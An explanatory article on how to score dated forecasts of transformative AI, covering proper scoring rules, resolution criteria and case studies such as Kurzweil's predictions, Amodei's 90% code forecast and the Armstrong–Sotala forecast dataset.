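# Scoring dated forecasts of transformative AI, and how much such forecasts count as evidence

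## What does it mean to score a forecast with a date in it?

People have forecast the arrival of machine intelligence since the 1950s, often with a date. They include AI researchers, company executives, survey panels, and professional and amateur forecasters. Scoring such a forecast means comparing it with what happened, using a rule fixed beforehand, and expressing the result as a number. Atmospheric scientists developed much of the method, as Gneiting and Raftery note in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (2005). It works well for weather because a forecaster who gives the chance of rain every morning knows by evening whether it rained, and has a long record within a year. Forecasts of advanced AI are much harder to score because the event may be decades away, it happens at most once, and people disagree about what would count as advanced AI.

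Forecasts commonly use two terms for the event. *Transformative AI* comes from the foundation Open Philanthropy, where Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined it by its effect, as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is defined by ability, as a system that matches people across most intellectual tasks. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) uses a well-educated adult as the standard and divides that standard into ten mental abilities, while other definitions set a higher or different standard. AI could be transformative without being AGI. Karnofsky allowed that AI which read scientific papers, framed hypotheses and designed experiments might transform society while lacking many human abilities.

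The wording of a question can change the forecast date by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that every occupation would be automatable by 2116, even though the two events look nearly identical.

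### The forms a dated forecast takes

The simplest dated forecast gives only a year. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in 2025 that AI systems better than almost all humans at almost all things would exist "by 2026 or 2027", according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. When 2027 ends, a judge can mark that forecast right or wrong, or later count how many years it missed by, but cannot tell whether Amodei was 55% or 95% sure. In *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes the meteorologist Allan Murphy, who thought that forecasters who leave out their uncertainty generally cause "the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

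The best year for an uncertain forecaster to name also depends on how the forecast is scored. Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, lists squared error and absolute error among the common ways to score a single number. Expected absolute error is smallest at the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks the event is as likely as not to have happened. Expected squared error is smallest at the mean. A forecaster who gets credit only for the exact year should name the mode, the most probable year. When the forecaster's distribution has a long tail of late dates, the mode usually comes first and the mean can fall decades after it.

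A probability by a deadline carries more information. Karnofsky wrote in May 2016 that the chance of transformative AI within twenty years was at least 10%, which sets a deadline of May 2036. To score a forecast like this, a judge needs only the probability and a yes or no on whether the AI arrived in time. But a scoring rule needs a single number, and "at least 10%" doesn't give one, since a person whose real figure was 60% could have written the same sentence. Scoring by a deadline also ignores how early or late the AI arrives. Arrival in 2017 would count the same as arrival in 2035, and arrival in 2037 would count as a no.

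The fullest form of dated forecast gives a probability for every year or, equivalently, a curve showing the probability that the event has happened by each date. A forecast for a single deadline is one point on that curve. Few people give the whole curve. Grace and colleagues asked each respondent for three points and fitted a standard curve through them, so the probability for any other year depends partly on the choice of curve. The answers also depended on how the question was asked. Respondents who were given years and asked for probabilities reached 50% for machines outperforming people at every task 34 years out, while those who were given probabilities and asked for years reached it in 17. The researchers do not know which framing is more accurate and gave the two equal weight, so any score for the combined forecast partly reflects that decision.

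Some forecast curves apply only if a condition is met. In the spring of 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting methods, asked LEAP, its standing panel of AI experts and proven forecasters, about AGI. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. If these figures were one person's opinion, that person would put the unconditional chance by 2050 at 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%, and so would think AGI more likely absent than present in the "median year".

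A scenario is a story with dates in it. *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and several co-authors published in April 2025, narrates the coming years in detail and puts an explosive acceleration of AI progress in 2027. Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by then, but the story kept the earlier date because 2027 was still his modal year, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains. Several newspapers later compared the old mode with newer medians. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* calls this a mistake, but grants that the authors had not displayed the old medians prominently. A story this detailed is almost certain to be false somewhere, so a grader has to split it into separate claims and find out what probability, if any, the authors gave to each.

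A percentage next to a scenario may not be the probability of that scenario. The institute first reported 23% for a "rapid" scenario for 2030. Readers commenting on *Introducing LEAP* (2025) pointed out that the panelists had estimated what share of the panel would choose that scenario in 2030 as the closest match to reality, and the institute corrected its wording. A judge can therefore score the 23% only against the share of panelists who choose that scenario.

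### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not "play" by announcing something other than what they thought. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) proposed squaring the gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If a forecaster gives a 20% chance to AGI by the end of 2030, the score is (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 if AGI arrives in time and (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 if it does not. Lower is better, and a person who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens. Brier's original version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, rain and no rain, which doubles every figure and gives a range from 0 to 2. Both versions are still in use, so "a Brier score of 0.3" is ambiguous unless the version is given.

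The squaring is what makes the score honest. Let *p* be the forecaster's real belief and *q* the probability he or she reports. The forecaster expects the event with probability *p*, so the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

Multiplying out gives p − 2pq + q², which is the same as

(q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The second term does not depend on the report. The first is zero when q = p and positive otherwise, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting exactly what they believe. A scoring rule is *proper* if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief, and *strictly proper* if every other report has a worse one. Gneiting and Raftery trace the idea to the statistician I. J. Good in 1952. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit its first clear statement to a 1956 paper by John McCarthy.

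Absolute error, |q − outcome|, rewards forecasters for exaggerating their probabilities, although it looks like a more natural penalty than the Brier score. Its expected value is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q = p + q(1 − 2p), a straight line in *q*, so its lowest point is at one end. Anyone whose belief is above 50% does best to report 100%, and anyone below 50% does best to report 0%. With a belief of 70%, the expected penalty is 0.42 for reporting 70% and 0.30 for reporting 100%. Under the Brier score, the same reports have expected penalties of 0.21 and 0.30, so the honest report is better. Absolute error is harmless for a forecast in years, where reporting the median minimizes the expected penalty.

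The *logarithmic score* is the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. For the 20% forecast above, it is ln 0.2 = −1.61 if AGI arrives in time and ln 0.8 = −0.22 if it does not. Higher is better here, and zero is perfect. The rule is also strictly proper, because the expected score p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q) has slope p/q − (1 − p)/(1 − q) in q, which is zero only at q = p.

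The two rules differ most over events that a forecaster thought nearly impossible. Suppose one person gives an event 1%, another gives it 0.01%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, at 0.980 and 0.9998, but their logarithmic scores are −4.6 and −9.2. Metaculus, a forecasting website, notes in its *Scores FAQ* that a person who gave the event 0% would score minus infinity. It prefers logarithmic scores because it wants good forecasts of rare events with large consequences, while its rival Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score. Waghmare and Ziegel stress that the choice matters even with unlimited data, because two proper rules can rank the same pair of imperfect forecasters in opposite orders.

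Both rules extend beyond a single forecast and a single deadline. *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments* (Merkle and Hartman, 2018) describes a four-year tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, where competitors updated their probabilities daily until the event occurred or the deadline passed. The organisers calculated a Brier score for each day, averaged these scores over the days a question was open, and then averaged across questions. With this method, a forecaster who becomes certain only in the last month of a ten-year question barely improves their score.

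To score a whole curve of dates, one can add up the Brier scores at every possible deadline. Statisticians call the total the *continuous ranked probability score*, and for arrival dates it is measured in years. Suppose a forecaster puts half the probability on 2030 and half on 2040, and the event happens in 2035. The squared gap is 0.25 at every deadline in those ten years, so the total is 2.5 years. For a single date, the score is the size of the miss, so someone who said "2030" would get 5 years. This allows a fair comparison between people who gave a curve and people who gave only a year. This form of the score requires an arrival date, so it can't be calculated while the event is still pending.

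### Calibration, and why it is not enough

A forecaster is *calibrated* if events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Brier checked this for 85 rain forecasts and found the forecaster overconfident, because it rained after only about half of the forecasts of 80% or more.

A forecaster can easily be well calibrated without knowing anything about the particular case. In Brier's smaller sample of ten forecasts, it rained three times. A forecaster who had said "30%" all ten times would have been perfectly calibrated but would not have distinguished the rainy occasions from the dry ones. That forecaster would score 0.42 on Brier's doubled scale. The real forecasts, which went up and down with the weather, did better, scoring 0.19. Merkle and Hartman explain that an average Brier score equals the uncertainty in the events themselves, plus the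 forecaster's miscalibration, minus *discrimination*, the extent to which events given higher probabilities happened more often. The constant 30% forecast has no miscalibration and no discrimination, so its score of 0.42 comes entirely from the uncertainty in the events.

The same thing happens with forecasts of a quantity. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) simulated 10,000 occasions on which an ideal forecaster saw the current state of the atmosphere, while another ignored it and gave the long-run spread of outcomes every time. Both passed a standard check of calibration, which tests whether outcomes fall evenly across the percentiles of the forecasts. The paper concludes that forecasts should be judged first on calibration and then on *sharpness*, meaning how narrow a range they concentrate on.

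Proper scores take account of both, but they can only be used to compare people who answered the same questions, a condition that Gneiting and Raftery insist on. A person who gives 5% to each of forty far-fetched events, none of which happens, gets an average Brier score of 0.0025, while the best possible forecaster of fair coin tosses gets 0.25. The difference comes entirely from the questions. For transformative AI alone, calibration can't be measured, because its arrival, or a deadline that passes without it, is only one data point, and measuring calibration takes many.

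### Accuracy and weight

Judging how good a forecast was requires knowing the outcome. Its *evidential weight* is a separate question, which is how much the forecast should have changed a listener's beliefs when it was made. That depends on what the listener could reasonably learn from it at the time, so later events don't change it.

Luck is one reason a worse forecaster can get a better score. Suppose the best available evidence gives an event a 60% chance. A careful forecaster says 60%, and a rash one says 95%. The careful forecaster has the better expected Brier score, 0.24 against 0.36, where lower is better. Properness guarantees this advantage only in expectation. If the event happens, the rash forecaster scores 0.0025 and the careful one 0.16, so on a single question the rash forecaster scores better 60% of the time. Over ten independent questions of the same kind, that falls to about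 17%.

A forecast can also score well and provide no evidence. The constant forecast of 30% does fairly well on rain, but a listener who already has the climate records learns nothing from it. A forecast is evidence for the listener only if the forecaster would have said something different had the facts been different. Statisticians express this comparison as a Bayes factor.

In 2016, Karnofsky weighed forecasts in this sense without any outcomes to check them against. The best available survey of AI researchers implied at least a 10% chance of human-level AI within twenty years, which agreed with Karnofsky's figure. Karnofsky still gave the survey little weight, reasoning that most respondents had probably answered off the cuff, without breaking the question into parts. Karnofsky's 10% rested more on long conversations with three technical advisers, all close friends and, by Karnofsky's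 own account, not a representative sample of researchers. Nobody can score that forecast before May 2036 unless transformative AI comes sooner, but Open Philanthropy had to decide in 2016 how much money and attention to commit based on it.

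## Who decides whether a prediction came true?

Before anyone can calculate a Brier or logarithmic score, someone has to record the outcome as a 1 or a 0. A gauge is enough to check a rain forecast, but a person has to work out what "AGI by 2030" meant and compare it with the world, and two careful people can disagree. A forecaster who gave 90% gets a Brier score of 0.01 if the grader rules that the event happened and 0.81 if not. Forecasting platforms try to limit disagreement by publishing *resolution criteria*, the written conditions for judging whether the event has happened. A question *resolves* when the platform applies them.

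### Four tests for "weakly general" AI

Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) has a broad title, but it resolves only when a single system passes all four of its specific tests.

One is a Turing test, in which judges chat by text with people and machines and try to tell which is which. The system must reliably pass a test at least as strict as the one for the silver award of the Loebner Prize, a former chatbot contest. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this is the hardest of the four criteria because it is the only one in which someone actively tries to make the machine fail. In February 2026 the business-school professor Ethan Mollick credited OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with passing an equivalent test, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Whether the test was equivalent is a matter of judgment. To decide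 what the criterion requires, Metaculus's administrators have looked at transcripts of past Loebner contests, where judges asked the chatbots trick questions.

Many of those trick questions came from the Winograd Schema Challenge, which is also the second test. A typical item is "The trophy does not fit in the suitcase because it is too big." The reader needs common sense to see that "it" is the trophy. The system must get at least 90% right. Mollick thought GPT-3, a model from 2020, had already done this.

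The third test is the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam. The system must work from images of the pages and match the 75th percentile of human students, which was a score of 600 in 2016. Mollick credited GPT-4 with passing this test, and AI has since gone far beyond it. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records that Google DeepMind's Gemini Deep Think reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. But some copies of the Metaculus wording also require that the system's training data include fewer than ten SAT exams. Developers train large models on much of the public web, so a grader who applied that clause literally might fail all of them, or be unable to check whether they meet it.

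The last test is an old Atari game, *Montezuma's Revenge*. The system must learn it from the screen images alone and explore all 24 rooms after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play. Mollick considered only this test unmet. The question also requires a "unified" system that can, for example, explain its answer to an SAT problem or describe what it is doing in the game. A developer could not qualify by adding a separate game-playing program to a chatbot. Mollick's three passes came from three different models, so they would not meet this requirement by themselves, although a newer model could presumably repeat all three.

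The question about "weakly general" AI had not resolved by late July 2026, when Metaculus showed a median forecast of 3 September 2027, and AI Forecast Ledger still listed it as pending on 4 September 2026. If Mollick is right, it remains open because it requires a system to play an old video game. AI companies have little commercial reason to train their best models on this game under these rules, so the resolution date depends partly on when someone tries. Forecasters have to allow for that, and the median is not a predicted date for AGI.

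### Naming a judge in advance

Another approach is to let a particular person decide. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 experts and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accuracy on short-range, mostly geopolitical questions. One question asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The question is easy to resolve, and it can't go out of date as an Atari game can, because Bostrom can take account of whatever AI becomes.

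The drawback is that participants also had to predict what Bostrom would do. He might die, decline to comment or apply a stricter standard than most people would. A forecaster who gives AGI by 2030 a 20% chance, and thinks Bostrom would confirm it in 80% of those cases, should answer 16%, ignoring the chance that he confirms it before it exists. Relying on a majority of a panel, as LEAP does, makes the answer depend less on one person's health and opinions.

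The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor combined a fixed test with human judges when they bet against each other on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Kurzweil bet that one would. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), and goes to a charity of the winner's choice. Kurzweil published the rules in *A wager on the Turing test* (2002). The two men, or people they designate, choose a third person to join them on a committee, which picks three judges and three human "foils". Each judge then chats by text with the computer and with each foil for two hours apiece, for a total of 24 hours of interviews.

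To pass, the computer must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human. The judges rank the four candidates from least to most human, and the computer's median rank must also be at least as high as that of two of the three foils.

Even these rules do not specify how many trials the computer has to pass in a test session, which consists of at least three. Suppose the computer is so convincing that the judges can only guess, so each ranks the four candidates at random and labels the lowest one a machine. That computer would pass a single trial about 56% of the time. In a session of three trials, it would pass at least one 92% of the time, but all three only 18% of the time. The committee can settle the question before the final session, and both bettors have an interest in settling it while neither knows which reading would help him.

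In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman "passed" a much easier Turing test. Accepting that result would have helped Kurzweil, but he found the chatbot lacking, posted a transcript of his conversation with it, and predicted a long period of dubious claims that computers had passed. The Long Now Foundation, which administers the bet, allows no partial wins. *The Rules of Long Bets* explains that requiring every bet to be won or lost forces people to be clear about the terms at the start.

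### Grading Kurzweil

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* described life in 2009 and 2019 in detail, without probabilities or resolution criteria. In *Assessing Kurzweil*, Armstrong (2013) split the predictions for 2009 into 172 statements and recruited nine volunteers to grade them on a five-point scale, from "true" through "cannot decide" to "false". They judged 42% true or weakly true and 46% false or weakly false. A second group, recruited through a volunteering website, put those figures at 30% and 57%. Kurzweil himself counted 102 of 108 predictions correct (94%), or 127 of 147 (86%) in another version.

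Kurzweil's score would have depended far more on who graded him than on which scoring rule was used. If he had given every statement a probability of 90%, his average Brier score would have been 0.12 on his own lower count, much better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If everything short of "weakly true" counts as false, the first group's grades would have given him 0.47 and the second group's 0.57.

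Vanity may explain some of this gap, but not necessarily all of it. People counted the predictions differently, reaching totals of 108, 147 and 172. One volunteer marked "Intelligent roads are in use, primarily for long-distance travel" as false and the next sentence, which said that local roads were still mostly conventional, as true, so a failed prediction about roads scored one out of two. Splitting a prediction into separate statements can also lower the forecaster's score, since four statements that rest on one wrong assumption can produce four misses where Kurzweil might have counted one. And some statements were vague enough that a sympathetic reader and a sceptical one could both defend their grades.

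Armstrong later repeated the exercise for 2019, with 34 volunteers and 105 statements. The volunteers judged about 24% of the statements true or weakly true and half plainly false. They agreed unanimously on only five, all of them false. A single word could change the verdict. Under the instructions in *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, a prediction of a major pandemic "in 2018" was to count as false or weakly false, but a prediction of one "around 2018" would have been true or weakly true.

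The instructions also told volunteers to ignore how trivial a statement was, so a prediction that people would breathe oxygen would have counted as a success. This keeps the grading simple but makes the percentage hard to interpret. Armstrong thought even 30% was far better than chance for statements as specific as Kurzweil's. When readers asked what the chance rate was, he replied that the predictions were too varied and ambiguous to establish one. Another outside grader, Dan Luu, put Kurzweil's accuracy at 7% in *Futurist predictions* (2022). Outside graders rate Kurzweil's accuracy much lower than he does, but they disagree on the number.

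### What a near miss is worth

The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, avoids some of these problems. Each edition ends with about ten predictions for the next twelve months, usually naming an event and a threshold, and the next edition grades them. By the report's own count, the 69 predictions graded so far include 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses.

That record is 48% if only full hits count, 57% if a partial earns half a point, 59% if partials are left out, and 67% if they count as hits. The choice matters even more for the ten predictions from 2025, which produced two hits, five partials and three misses. Their success rate ranges from 20% to 70%, depending on how the partials are scored.

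The authors call a prediction partial when they had the right direction but got a specific condition wrong, such as the size of a deal or the company involved. Under yes-or-no criteria, all thirteen partials would be misses. Half credit is a reasonable way to describe a track record because it separates a near miss from a complete failure, but it causes problems when forecasts come with probabilities. Suppose a forecaster expects a hit with probability 40%, a partial with probability 30% and a miss with probability 30%. If the grader enters a partial as 0.5 in the Brier formula, the forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the expected credit, 55%, even though they see only a 40% chance that the event happens as described.

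The State of AI Report gives no credit for predictions that come true after their deadline. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China. It marked this a miss in 2019, but by 2022 chips were at the centre of American export controls. The report defends this strictness by arguing that a forecast has to be able to fail on timing. This is surely right for dated forecasts, since the date is the point of the forecast.

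### Did AI write 90% of the code?

On 10 March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, that the world was not far from the point "where AI is writing 90 percent of the code". He added, "I think we'll be there in three to six months", and said that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI writes "essentially all of the code" (Council on Foreign Relations, *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, 2025).

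The six-month forecast has a clear end date, 10 September 2025, but Amodei did not say whose code he meant or what counted as code. His remark about twelve months is almost impossible to prove wrong because he said "may".

If he meant the whole software industry, the forecast failed by a wide margin. DX's *AI-authored code has nearly doubled, but so has PR size* (2026) surveyed developers at more than 400 organisations and put the AI-written share at 51.9% in the second quarter of 2026, up from 27.4% in the first. These are developers' own estimates, and DX treats them as a rough guide to how much coding work people hand to AI. *A year of AI disclosure in critical packages* (2026) looked for explicit signs of AI involvement in changes to 5,682 widely used open-source repositories, and found them in 0.48% of changes in August 2025 and 5.32% in July 2026. Many programmers use AI without declaring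 it, so those figures are minimums, but the real share would have to be far higher for the forecast to be true of the whole industry.

A more charitable reading is that Amodei was talking about Anthropic. A little over seven months after the forecast, *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, from the safety research group Redwood Research, concluded that the forecast had failed there too. Drawing partly on conversations with Anthropic staff, Redwood estimated that AI wrote about half of the lines merged into the company's shared codebase. A minority of teams had reached 90%. Redwood thought the share might be closer to 90% than to 50% if the count also included scripts run once and thrown away.

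Amodei has defended the forecast on the narrower reading. He told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, in an interview that it was "absolutely true" within Anthropic and several companies it worked with, then qualified this by saying it was true of "many teams" but "not uniformly". In early 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in the interview *Dario Amodei*, that it had happened "at least at some places", including Anthropic. He also called it "a very weak criterion", explaining that people had wrongly taken him to mean that companies would need 90% fewer engineers.

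Later figures from the company do not quite settle whether the forecast came true. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged in May 2026, fourteen months after the forecast. A footnote explains that company leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experimental code. It adds that the 80% figure is conservative, since some of the remaining lines were generated automatically rather than written by a person. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* (2026) covered the same document and used the higher figure in its headline.

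Other graders have objected to counting lines at all. One evaluation, posted online as *Dario Amodei*, ruled the forecast "False in the relevant sense" on the grounds that the number of lines is not a relevant measure. A reader replied that lines are a fairly natural measure of an amount of code. The reader has a point, because Amodei gave a percentage of code, and a grader who replaces it with a better measure of productivity is grading a different forecast.

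The forecast missed its deadline if "the code" means merged code at Anthropic or code across the industry, the most ordinary readings. It holds for some teams, and perhaps for Anthropic as a whole if throwaway scripts count. Redwood suggested that Amodei's words implied a probability of about 65% that the forecast would come true by the six-month mark. That would give him a Brier score of 0.42 if it failed and 0.12 if it came true, so whether he did worse or better than someone who said 50% depends on how "the code" is defined.

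### Making verdicts harder to dispute

The best time to write criteria is before anyone knows the outcome, but AI Forecast Ledger, which grades prominent public predictions, often has to write them after the forecast. It publishes its criteria and evidence and has two AI models check verdicts blind. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would "do better than radiologists" within five years. The Ledger tested whether AI had displaced radiologists by about 2021, and it marked the prediction as missed because the number of radiologists had grown. That test is a fair reading of his advice about training, but it doesn't measure whether AI could read scans better than people, and blind checking would not reveal the mismatch.

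Outside graders remove the most obvious conflict of interest. Redwood pointed out that Amodei had an incentive to suggest that his prediction had come true, and Kurzweil had the same incentive. But outsiders also make choices, such as which forecasts to grade. The Ledger selects the "loudest" predictions, and only one of its first five settled forecasts was a hit. We can't infer much about AI forecasts in general from such a small and unusual sample. Using several graders, as Armstrong did, at least shows how much the result depends on who is judging.

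Published reasons can make self-grading useful. The State of AI Report never edits a prediction after publication and gives a reason for every verdict, so readers can challenge any of them. Its score of 48% is hardly flattering. *AI 2027* has also graded its own scenario. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026), which grades a well-known 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027, also states in advance what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it harder for a grader to explain away contrary evidence later.

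One more sentence in March 2025 would have prevented most of the argument over the 90% forecast. Amodei could have said that by 10 September Claude would be writing at least 90% of the lines merged into Anthropic's production codebase, excluding automatically generated files, and that the company would publish the figure. Redwood later asked for something similar, an official number with a clear account of what it included.

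## What do the predictions whose dates have passed show?

Until human-level AI arrives, every expired forecast of its arrival date will have been wrong, however good the forecasters were. Writers often cite the earliest forecasts of machine intelligence, which expired decades ago, as proof that AI researchers are too optimistic. Some of those forecasts were wildly optimistic, but to work out what the failures prove, we need to know what people predicted and how later writers chose which forecasts to count.

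### Forecasts from 1957 to 1970

Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, made the best-known early forecasts. *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958) listed four things that they expected to happen within ten years. Simon had read the paper at a banquet of the Operations Research Society of America on 14 November 1957, so the deadline was November 1967. They predicted that a digital computer would be "the world's chess champion, unless the rules bar it from competition", that a computer would "discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem", and that a computer would write music that critics accepted as having "considerable aesthetic value". They also predicted that most theories in psychology would take "the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements". These quotations come from the text reprinted in Conversable Economist's *1957 when machines that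 think learn and create arrived* (2020).

The chess forecast clearly failed, since IBM's Deep Blue didn't beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, until 1997, forty years after the talk. Whether the theorem and music forecasts came true depends on who decides what is important or beautiful. The psychology forecast could hardly fail, because any theory written in ordinary prose is a qualitative statement. The talk's most ambitious claim can't be scored because it has no deadline. Simon and Newell expected machines to handle a range of problems "coextensive with the range to which the human mind has been applied", but said only that this would happen "in a visible future".

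Simon later predicted something close to AGI, saying that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser (2016), who traced many early forecasts to their original texts for Open Philanthropy, dates this one to 1960. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that lists failed predictions, cites a 1965 book, which moves the deadline from 1980 to 1985. Simon was wrong by either date. Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in some jobs, such as face-to-face service. But people can have a comparative advantage in a job that a machine could also do, so the context doesn't weaken the claim much.

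Marvin Minsky, another founder, was cautious in 1961, when he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence". By 1967 he was "convinced" that within a generation "few compartments of intellect will remain outside the machine's realm". He probably did not make the most famous forecast attributed to him. In *Shaky, the first electronic person*, an article for *Life* magazine, Darrach (1970) quoted him as promising a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky denied having said it and wrote a long rebuttal. Muehlhauser gives other reasons to distrust the article. For example, Darrach called Alan Turing "Ronald" and imagined the robot Shakey exploring the moon for months, when it could barely get down a straight corridor.

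The statistician I. J. Good, who helped originate the idea of proper scoring, was more careful about uncertainty than Simon or Minsky. In 1959 he guessed that a "really useful artificial brain" would take 20 years "multiplied or divided by 1 1/2", which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. This guess was conditional on it happening within a century, which he thought was "odds on". In 1962 he guessed 1978 for an explosion of machine intelligence. By 1970 he expected an "ultraintelligent machine", one far better than any person at every intellectual activity, in "c. 1994 ± 10", sixteen years later than his 1962 guess.

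In 1965 Good also made a forecast that a judge can score. He thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. If he meant 55%, his Brier score is 0.30, slightly worse than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. Minsky gave no number in 1967, but if "convinced" meant 95%, his score is 0.90, a difference that lists of failed predictions ignore when they treat the two men as equally wrong.

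### Forecasts after 1970

Muehlhauser found that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the early failures had embarrassed the field. The record therefore doesn't fit the joke that AI researchers have been promising human-level AI in twenty years ever since the 1950s. The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that captured specialists' knowledge for narrow commercial tasks. A collection of published forecasts that Muehlhauser examined includes only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the AI scientist David Waltz. Both extrapolated the growth of computing power to the point where it would match their estimates of the brain's.

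The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made a dated forecast at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"* quotes his best-known sentence, "Within thirty years, we will have the technological means to create superhuman intelligence." Boys Who Cried AI marks Vinge wrong as of 2023 on the basis of that sentence. But in the same paper, *Technological Singularity*, Vinge mentioned the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, and so he gave a range: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, kept the same range. A fair grader would use the range, since Vinge offered it to make his claim specific, and would leave the forecast open until the end of 2030.

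### Ninety-five dates

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was the first systematic attempt to study such forecasts together. It drew on a literature search that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had done for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). They found 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a timeline for human-level AI.

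The timelines came in many forms, so Stuart Armstrong reduced each to a single "median" date. If a forecaster named a year with a 50% chance, he used that year. If the forecast was a range, he took the midpoint, and if it combined the opinions of several experts, he took the median expert's date. Some people gave a date only for partial AI or for superintelligent AI. Armstrong used those dates unchanged because he reasoned that the two kinds were about equally common.

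Armstrong had to interpret some statements. "Within thirty years", for example, could mean a range, with a midpoint fifteen years away, or a deadline. AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasting, points out in its *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* that his method can place "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" fifty years apart, although the speakers probably meant much the same thing. AI Impacts instead recorded the earliest year by which each statement implied that AI was more likely than not. It also cut the list to 65 predictions by removing duplicates, survey results entered as if they were one person's view, and other doubtful entries. The median date was 2037 by this method and 2030 by Armstrong's.

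Armstrong and Sotala found little agreement, and gaps of fifty years between experts' dates were common. The clearest pattern was that 21 of the 62 predictions they classed as expert (34%) and 13 of the 33 others (39%) gave dates 16 to 25 years after the forecast. One popular explanation is that forecasters choose such dates out of self-interest, because a date about twenty years away is close enough to make their work seem important but too far off to be proved wrong during their careers. The cluster is consistent with that motive, but it would look the same if the forecasters sincerely believed their dates.

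Armstrong and Sotala also tested the "Maes-Garreau law", which Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired* magazine, named in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that AI will arrive just before they die, in time to save them. For the 55 predictions where they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, Armstrong and Sotala compared the predicted date with the expected year of death. Only 12 of the 55 predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death.

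They did not give a chance rate for comparison. If the dates were spread evenly from thirty years before the expected death to thirty years after it, about a sixth of them, or nine out of 55, would fall in that window. The actual count, twelve, is not much more than that. AI Impacts tested the law another way. If people aim for the end of their own lives, predicted waiting time should fall clearly with the forecaster's age. In the cleaned data, the correlation between the two was −0.017, practically zero. The law therefore has little support, at least for published forecasts.

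### The spreadsheet error

The paper's most damaging finding was that experts' predictions looked just like non-experts'. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) repeated this finding, reporting a standard deviation of 26 years for experts and 27 for non-experts. If the two groups really gave the same answers, expertise would seem to add nothing.

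The comparison between experts and non-experts was a mistake. Katja Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the public spreadsheet had no column showing who was an expert. Eight columns recorded how each person had reached the prediction, and one of these was headed "expert authority". That label applied to 62 predictions and not to the other 33, matching the paper's counts of experts and non-experts. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that someone had misread the column.

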